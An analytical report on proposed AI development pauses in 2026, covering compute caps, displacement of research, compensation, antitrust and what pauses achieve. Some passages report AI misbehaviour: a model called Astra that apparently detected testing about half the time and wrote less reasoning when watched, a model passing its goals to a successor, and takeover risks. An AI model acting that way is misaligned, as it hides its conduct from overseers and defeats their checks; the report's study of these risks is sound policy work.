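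Pachocki gave no first limit or starting date for the plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He suggested that one condition for going further could be a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. But he did not say how anyone would measure such a milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). American companies might also break antitrust law by agreeing on a limit among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A law that set the limit would avoid much of this antitrust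 risk.

### Limits on inputs or on risk?

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether to restrict the inputs to AI research or to block only work that fails a safety standard. Amodei favours the second approach, and would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. He argues that the danger of AI depends heavily on how carefully companies build it, and a rule of this kind rewards care by letting a company go ahead if it can show its next model is safe.

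The AI Futures Project made a similar case in August. A fixed percentage cap gains most of its extra time early, when models are still fairly weak, although the time would be more useful later. A cap also gives companies no reason to choose a safer design that needs more compute. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company should withdraw the model, but a compute cap would not require that. A good safety rule would do better on all three points.

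Its drawback is that somebody has to judge how dangerous a company's work is. The AI Futures Project gave the example of limiting each of three companies to a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Across all three, that adds up to about 40% over a year and a half. Enforcing even this very loose limit would mean telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and METR's published assessment of AI companies gave no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press the assessors for favourable verdicts, and a hostile government could use the verdicts to punish a company it disliked. Compute is much easier to count, and a cap on it applies equally to all the leading companies.

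By December, Lifland argued that compute caps were the better method for now, though he still thought the government should be able to block dangerous models. Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree on waiting periods, risk assessments and independent evaluators inside the companies. They disagree mainly about what to do while nobody can measure the risk well. Lifland would slow everyone down, while Amodei's rule would let a company continue at full speed until its model reaches a threshold.

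Fist and colleagues take a position in between. They would first define when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and encourage companies to shift resources only once it does. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they want preparations that have little downside if the danger never arrives.

Displacement matters less under a safety rule, which fits Helen Toner's view of OpenAI's August pause. Work that moved to other models would be acceptable if those models met the safety standard, but a cap on all capability research would still count that work.

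### What all the rules have in common

All these rules depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. A safety rule does too, because a company that fails the standard has to stop, and somebody has to confirm that it has. Lifland sees two main ways for a company to defeat such checks. It can use compute that the auditors don't know about, or record capability research as something else.

A broad cap removes most of the permitted places for displaced work to go, but it increases the reward for hiding or mislabelling that work. A cap on single runs leaves more of those places open, but a company that can legally run unlimited experiments has little reason to disguise them.

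Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish their figures where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety documents required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, then moving to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. Chief executives and boards who could be held liable for the figures would want to be sure of them, and would probably set up their own checks. Executives could still lie, and staff could still deceive their managers.

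## Who would be paid for pausing, and would payment reduce displacement?

Companies would have less reason to hide or relabel research if they lost less by pausing. Governments or rivals could therefore compensate a company that pauses, with money or something else it values.

### What six idle weeks cost

Suppose a company pays $2.50 an hour for each of 100,000 chips and leaves them idle for six weeks, or 1,008 hours:

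100,000 chips × 1,008 hours × $2.50 = $252 million

If the company owns the chips, switching them off saves only the cost of electricity, which is about $10 million at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

If the company sells 80% of the hours to customers at the same $2.50, it earns $202 million and loses only $50 million. It would break even at $3.13 an hour. But a company that was using the chips for training presumably expected the run to be worth more than these sales.

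The new model will also be late. Suppose it would have added $500 million a month to profits, and the company permanently loses six weeks of that profit because its rivals release their next models on time.

| Cost of the pause | Chips idle | 80% of hours sold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold chip time | $252 million | $50 million |
| Lost profit from the late model | $690 million | $690 million |
| Total | $942 million | $740 million |

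In this example, selling the hours reduces the total cost by only about a fifth. The company might also lose staff, investors or a lead that took years to build. These losses depend heavily on what rivals do. If rivals pause too, the company keeps its position and needs much less compensation.

### Who has proposed compensation for AI companies

There seems to be no detailed public plan for paying AI companies directly to pause. The closest is the Institute for Progress's idea of giving companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, write guidelines in advance, including plans to keep the companies commercially viable. It leaves the size and form of the incentives open.

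Revenue from customers is the cheapest compensation because taxpayers pay nothing. Larsen and Dean's cap also builds it in by pushing most of the freed chips towards serving customers. But if all the leading companies shifted chips this way at once, prices would fall. A 30% fall would reduce the $202 million in the example to $141 million.

A government could also buy the freed compute for safety research. The Institute for Progress suggests that CAISI sign contracts with the leading companies that include compute subsidies for their alignment teams. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work. A full year of that budget would pay for the chips in the example for two weeks. The same report describes a $2.5 billion Department of Energy programme that acts as a guaranteed customer for new power lines that might otherwise be uneconomical. The report does not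 suggest this for chips, but a government could promise to buy any chip hours that a paused company failed to sell.

Tax relief has received less attention. felipecalerof's proposed tax on research compute would lower a company's tax bill if it cut back, and the revenue could help society prepare for more capable AI. A tax credit for pausing would create a similar incentive, but it would be worth little to a company without taxable profits unless the government paid it out in cash.

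Buying the chips would be a much bigger step, and nobody seems to have worked out a scheme for it. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, as much as renting them for about 71 weeks at $2.50 an hour. A purchase would make sense only for a long restriction. Once it owned the chips, the government could use them for safety research or rent them out for permitted work.

Countries might want compensation too. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training and dangerous research, while its members could keep using today's safer AI applications. The draft mostly covers limits and verification, and its main benefit to members is this continued access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation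 Treaty is more generous, because it promises help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

### How payment has worked elsewhere

Governments have often paid fishermen to scrap boats or give up licences when there were too many boats for the available fish. A programme in New England removed 79 boats in the 1990s, but by 2000 about 60 previously inactive boats had started fishing for the same species, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress. Paying only the leading AI companies to pause would carry a similar risk that other companies would start training in their place.

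*Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) argued that buybacks can make overfishing worse if boat owners expect them. Suppose a boat costs $1 million and would earn only $900,000, so nobody builds it. If an owner expects a 50% chance of later selling it to the government for $400,000, its expected value rises to $1.1 million and the boat becomes worth building. An AI company that expected payment for each idle chip would likewise have a reason to order more chips.

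A company might also threaten to do something harmful so that a government will pay it not to. Under a United Nations climate scheme, chemical plants could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product. Schneider and Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants had raised their output of such waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying more. An AI company could announce an enormous training run, hoping to be paid to cancel it. A government could reduce this problem by basing payments on the company's past compute use.

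In August 2023, during a heatwave, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms received $31.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in Texas, compared with about $9 million for the bitcoins it mined. Most of the credits came from selling back electricity that Riot had bought in advance at a low fixed price. The arrangement works well because a meter measures how much power a miner uses, and miners need to cut back for only a few hours at a time.

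Riot's machines also sat idle without power, whereas an AI company can move paused chips to other research. And paying Riot did not reduce its later mining. By the end of 2024, it had roughly tripled its computing power, mostly with money from selling shares. The credits made the business more profitable, which would have helped it expand. Payments to an AI company could have the same effect, even if it kept every promise during the pause.

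Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that some owners deserved compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The money covered electricity that earlier law had allowed them to produce, and investments they had made after the government extended the plants' lives in 2010. The court did not require payment for the extra electricity promised in that extension. A similar rule for AI, covering past investments but excluding some future profits, could give companies less reason to buy chips in the hope of compensation.

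The payments settled the owners' claims but did not affect what replaced the nuclear power. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found that mainly coal power and imported electricity replaced it. Paying a company to stop something does not prevent displacement unless the government also restricts what takes its place.

### What a government would get for its money

The terms of the payment matter more than its size. Suppose a government pays the $740 million from the earlier example for a six-week halt. If research stops completely and progress is delayed by the full 42 days, each day of delay costs about $18 million. If the company stops only one pretraining run and continues its experiments, each day of delay would cost roughly $250 million to $370 million, based on Lifland's estimate of a delay of two to three days.

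A public purchase of compute would reduce displacement more than a cash payment because safety researchers would be using the chips. The company could still spend the revenue on more chips, but these would take months to arrive. The main difficulty is finding enough useful safety work to fill 100 million chip-hours at short notice.

Some of the money would also go to companies that would have paused without it. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in 2026 without being offered payment. If a quarter of the pauses a government paid for would have happened anyway, each pause that the payments caused would cost a third more. Paying companies for pauses after accidents would be worse, because it would reduce the penalty for carelessness.

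### Why saved allowances recreate an overhang

Under a cap on research compute, a government could instead compensate a company by letting it save its unused allowance for later. This costs taxpayers nothing and makes pausing easier, but companies can then use their saved allowances all at once.

Suppose a company receives permits for 100 units of compute a year and can save the ones it doesn't use. If it uses 50 in each of the first two years, it can use 200 in the third, four times as much as the year before. The saved permits create a compute overhang. The company doesn't need a stock of idle chips, because it can rent chips when it wants to use the permits. The European Union's carbon market had a similar problem in 2013, when companies held about two billion surplus permits, enough to cover more than a year's emissions.

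Better algorithms would make the problem worse for AI. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, a unit saved for two years will do as much as eight units would have done at the start. A regulator would have to cut the value of saved allowances by about 65% a year to cancel this gain. It could instead make them expire after a few months, but companies would then hurry to use them.

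Companies might also save allowances in the hope that the rules will change. In 2002, Germany limited how much electricity each nuclear reactor could produce before it had to close. The energy company EnBW ran its Neckarwestheim 1 reactor at reduced power so that it would still be open after the 2009 election. The new government extended the lives of Germany's reactors the following year.

If companies could sell their allowances, a small company could earn money by pausing. But selling them to a leading company could increase the danger, so felipecalerof considers such trading less suitable for AI than for carbon.

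### Why rivals cannot simply pay one another

AI companies might prefer to arrange compensation among themselves, perhaps through a fund that pays whichever company has to stop. This is risky under American antitrust law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. In other cases, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm under the "rule of reason".

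If a court treated a joint slowdown as a simple limit on output, it would be unlikely to allow it even for a compelling safety reason, according to Holland & Knight. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own development schedule.

Payments between rivals would add to the legal risk. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), it ruled that one provider of bar-exam courses could not agree to leave the Georgia market to another in return for a share of the revenue. A leading AI company that paid a rival to postpone a training run might struggle to persuade a court that its case was different.

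Within a week of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, four consumers filed the first lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would not wait for one. The consumers want triple damages and a court order. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

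Some lawyers think a joint slowdown could be legal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (in French) cites David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and therefore helps competition. The article also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. An agreement on minimum safety standards could similarly hold back a public benefit if it discouraged companies from exceeding them.

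Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious and suggested that regulation combined with an exemption would protect existing companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, but invited companies with concerns to a meeting.

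Officials could clarify the law without creating an exemption. In 2014, the two agencies stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq describes this as a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but a less useful one for agreements about when to train or release them. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Neither option would prevent customers from suing, although a court might take the agencies' view into account.

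Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name them. One expert warned that a 1978 Supreme Court decision might bar courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

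Joint research would not necessarily protect an industry-wide pause from antitrust law. Federal guidelines issued in 2000 presumed joint research lawful if at least three comparable, independent efforts remained outside it, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A pause that included nearly all the leading companies would leave too few independent efforts to meet that condition.

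A government could avoid much of this legal risk by offering to pay each company separately. It could also make the offer conditional on enough other companies accepting. Each company could then accept without negotiating with its rivals or risking being the only one to stop.

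## When does displacement defeat the purpose of a pause?

Whether displacement defeats a pause depends on what the pause is for. The 1963 test ban moved nuclear tests underground, which reduced fallout but did little to stop the development of new weapons. An AI company may pause a training run to repair a safeguard, gain time for safety research, delay a dangerous capability, or show rivals and governments that restraint is possible. Moving the chips to other work can defeat some of these purposes without affecting others.

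| Purpose | Harmless displacement | Damaging displacement | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a safeguard before a risky run | Work that doesn't depend on the broken safeguard | Another run with the same flaw | The run starts with the flaw still there |
| Gain time for safety research | Safety research, customers | Capability research by other methods | Safety methods lag behind the models as much as before |
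| Delay a dangerous capability | Customers, safety work that doesn't improve models | Experiments, RL, rivals' research, a larger run afterwards | The capability arrives on time, or first reaches someone less careful |
| Show that restraint is possible | Work that the company openly said would continue | Hidden capability research, large gains for rivals | Nobody else slows down, or nobody can tell that the company did |

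### Repairing a safeguard

Displacement matters least when a company only wants to fix something before a particular run. In August, OpenAI's researchers could move chips from Astra to other models without undoing the work on Astra's security. But in September, the weak point was the isolation of agents from the internet. Other advanced models probably relied on similar defences, so work moved to one of them could have had the same flaw.

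A repair can also fail for reasons unrelated to displacement. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had improved its security during the pause, but it still lacked a reliable way to check the model's behaviour.

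### Gaining time for safety research

Amodei wrote in September that the question about a pause had always been how to use the extra time. He saw no good answer in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment.

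*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so alignment research may not flourish while capability research is on hold. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and they mostly did theory, argued about philosophy or ran toy experiments. A commenter on the essay doubted that alignment research needs larger models. The essay's argument has little force against a six-week pause, because researchers can keep studying the models they have. It would matter more after several years, if researchers had learned most of what they could from those models.

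Moving staff to safety research can help it even if capabilities hardly slow down. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks add 11 to 12 person-years of work, though newcomers need some of that time to learn the job. The gain is smaller if their former colleagues keep improving the models by other methods, because the safety team may finish studying one model just as a more capable one replaces it.

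### When safety work also advances capabilities

If a company pauses training in order to move compute and staff to security, alignment or serving customers, displacement is the aim. But some of this work also makes models more capable.

Security work probably does the least to defeat the purpose of a pause, since making a model's weights harder to steal doesn't make the model more capable. Alignment work is more ambiguous. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, but better tasks and data usually make a model more capable too. Even serving customers can lead to more capable models, because a company can train on records of how customers use its models. It could also let an outside firm use those models to generate training data, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would forbid both practices.

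When it modelled its August proposal, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the AI Futures Project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. That makes the spillover one fifth:

Effective capability share = direct share + spillover × safety share = 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 10%

The spillover is an assumed value, and nobody seems to have measured it. If it were 0.6, the effective share would be 20%, above the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean considered.

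One way to judge a project is to ask whether the company would want the result in its next model even if the result did nothing for safety. It would want a set of repaired coding tasks that raises test scores, but not a tool that only catches misbehaviour. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from building its safety findings into its frontier models. It would also start by requiring companies to use at least about 5% of their compute for safety, a minimum low enough to do little harm if they used all of it for capabilities instead.

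Spillover that makes the next model more capable is a problem if the company paused to delay those capabilities, because it shortens the delay. If the company paused to fix its training tasks, the pause has still succeeded as long as the tasks are better.

### When a pause raises the risk

A pause meant to delay a dangerous capability becomes less effective whenever work returns to capability research, whether inside the company or at a rival. It usually still helps, and is worse than no pause only if the work that others add is more dangerous than the work that stopped.

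Let l be leakage, and let m be the danger of each added unit of work compared with each unit stopped. The pause raises the risk if

l × m > 1

Suppose a pause stops 10 units of capability research and others add 3. Leakage, the ratio of added to stopped work, is 0.3, so the pause increases total risk only if the added work is more than about 3.3 times (1 ÷ 0.3) as dangerous per unit as the stopped work. If the added work is equally dangerous, the pause removes 70% of the risk from the stopped work, and if it is twice as dangerous, 40%. If it is four times as dangerous, the added risk exceeds the risk removed by 20%.

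After a long, strict pause, m may be high. In a reply to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht predicts that motivated developers would look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps including hidden ones. A hidden project would have no outside evaluators and might have few safeguards. But m can also be below 1, for example if customers and staff move to a more careful company.

The test also works inside a company if leakage is replaced with the displacement share. In August, other OpenAI models gained about 85% as many RL chips as Astra-class models lost. If those chips all went to capability research, the restriction would have raised the risk only if work on the other models was more than about 1.2 times as dangerous per chip as work on Astra. This is unlikely because the other models were less capable, although they could run in less secure environments.

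Averages can mislead when rivals respond in different ways. Suppose a company cuts its research by 12 units. A careless rival adds 4 units, each four times as dangerous as a unit of anyone else's research, and followers do 6 units less because they have fewer new models to copy. Research outside the company falls by 2 units, but the danger from it rises by 10 (4 × 4 − 6). The pause still lowers the total risk, but only by 2 (12 − 10), even though total research falls by 14 units.

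The test leaves out the value of the time gained. If rivals' extra work added 2 units of risk, but safety research during the pause cut the risk from later work from 100 units to 95, the pause would still have reduced the risk overall.

It also assumes that danger rises steadily with work, but it may rise in jumps. Suppose a model becomes able to take over computers across the internet once its developer reaches 100 units of progress. Three extra units would leave a rival at 60 far below that threshold but push a rival at 98 past it. A pause that keeps the leader at 99 could therefore fail completely even if leakage is low.

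### Showing that restraint is possible

A company that pauses to set an example can let much of its other work continue if it is open about that work. Rivals visibly profiting would undermine the example more, because others would conclude that restraint isn't worthwhile. Fist and colleagues want any government policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries.

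Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But competition can also weaken safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety framework has stated since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a precedent, arguing that pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the 737 Max's limitations.

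Little evidence so far suggests that one company's pause has caused another's. Axios reported that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. But Fortune linked that pause to Anthropic's own incidents, so OpenAI's example probably influenced the disclosure more than the decision to pause, if it influenced either. According to Holland & Knight, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined Amodei's September call for a slowdown on the day he published it, but supporting a slowdown commits a company to much less than postponing a training run. Stronger evidence would be a rival delaying a run it was ready to start.

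The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could slow down step by step if they all trusted the same risk assessments. It compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by racing but both do better if both hold back, and each can reward the other's restraint in the next round. It also considers the arrangement very fragile, because one company breaking away could restart the race.

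### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed its pretraining run "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The delay was mainly meant to repair safeguards and, to some extent, to gain time for safety research. It could still succeed even if it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, as Lifland and his colleagues estimate. It would fail if Anthropic started the run in January with weights as easy to steal as in November, or with the same alignment problems.

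The evidence on this is incomplete. The new restricted clusters and repaired software flaws are directly relevant, and Mathur reports that Anthropic also assesses whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. These measures don't prove that a skilled attacker would now fail. Anthropic has said it must be satisfied with its progress before restarting, so outsiders can't say in advance what would make it wait longer.

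The small experiments that continue during the delay could also undermine its security purpose, because they produce algorithms worth stealing. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments, according to Mathur, so some of it presumably still happens outside them. Where the displaced work runs may matter more for security than how much of it there is.

The small effect on capabilities does count against calling the delay a slowdown. Amodei announced it in an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and he described it as a significant concession, according to the Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*. In September, he had worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Two or three days would barely change that timeline.

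Postponing the training run was only one of several measures, though. Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If its researchers went without that model for long, this may have slowed them more than postponing the run did. Postponing the run also seems unlikely to have raised overall risk, since there is no good evidence that rivals sped up because of it.

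### Four positions on pausing

Amodei prefers slowing down to stopping, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Slowing down suits repairing safeguards, because a company can hold back one run while it fixes a specific problem. It is much less suited to gaining the year or two he wants for alignment. If each postponed run gains two to three days, gaining a single year would take about 120 to 180 of them, so nearly all of the time would have to come from the legislation he proposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the value of Anthropic's example. He argues that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic encourages others both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate.

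Lifland and his colleagues want to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. A halt would do the most to delay dangerous capabilities, because companies could not use the freed chips for experiments or RL. It would also be a more convincing signal to China than postponing one training run, because it would cost American companies far more.

Lifland's side disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research needs, which it expects to be many years. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would need only about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The plan therefore depends on an agreement with China, which would also reduce leakage by covering more developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* argues that almost nobody wants a one-sided pause, and quotes the activist group Pause AI calling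 for a treaty that China would also sign. If negotiations failed, Lifland's side would have used up part of the American lead, though according to ChinaTalk, a slowdown would use up less of it than many people expect.

Leicht opposes a pause but takes pacing seriously, by which he means being able to choose how fast AI develops. He fears that a pause would push work into new and hidden projects, or in other words that l and m would both be high. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that he treats a pause as randomly resetting the situation, when its point is to buy time to improve it. Leicht accepted this as fair and said he hadn't developed the argument well, but he still expected a pause to damage the industry's finances and redirect some of its compute. His argument is about a long halt across the industry, so it gives little reason to oppose a six-week delay at one company.

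To pace AI development, Leicht would apply three kinds of rule in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. The safety standards would help with repairing safeguards. Limits on progress would do more to delay a capability, because they would apply whichever method a company switched to, whereas he thinks companies could easily game limits on inputs. He also wants to keep AI slow enough that alarmed politicians don't crack down on the whole industry, which is a purpose outside the four.

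Critics such as Tech Trenches see an unverified pause as closer to publicity. Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's old start date or its new one, and new products kept arriving on schedule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

This criticism most weakens the argument that the delay sets an example for others. A rival that can't verify a pause has good reason to assume that the work is continuing, and no reason to slow down in return. The criticism matters less for security and alignment, because a repaired safeguard protects a model whether or not outsiders saw the repair. A company can also be motivated by both safety and publicity, for example if it postpones a run to protect its weights and times the announcement to look good.
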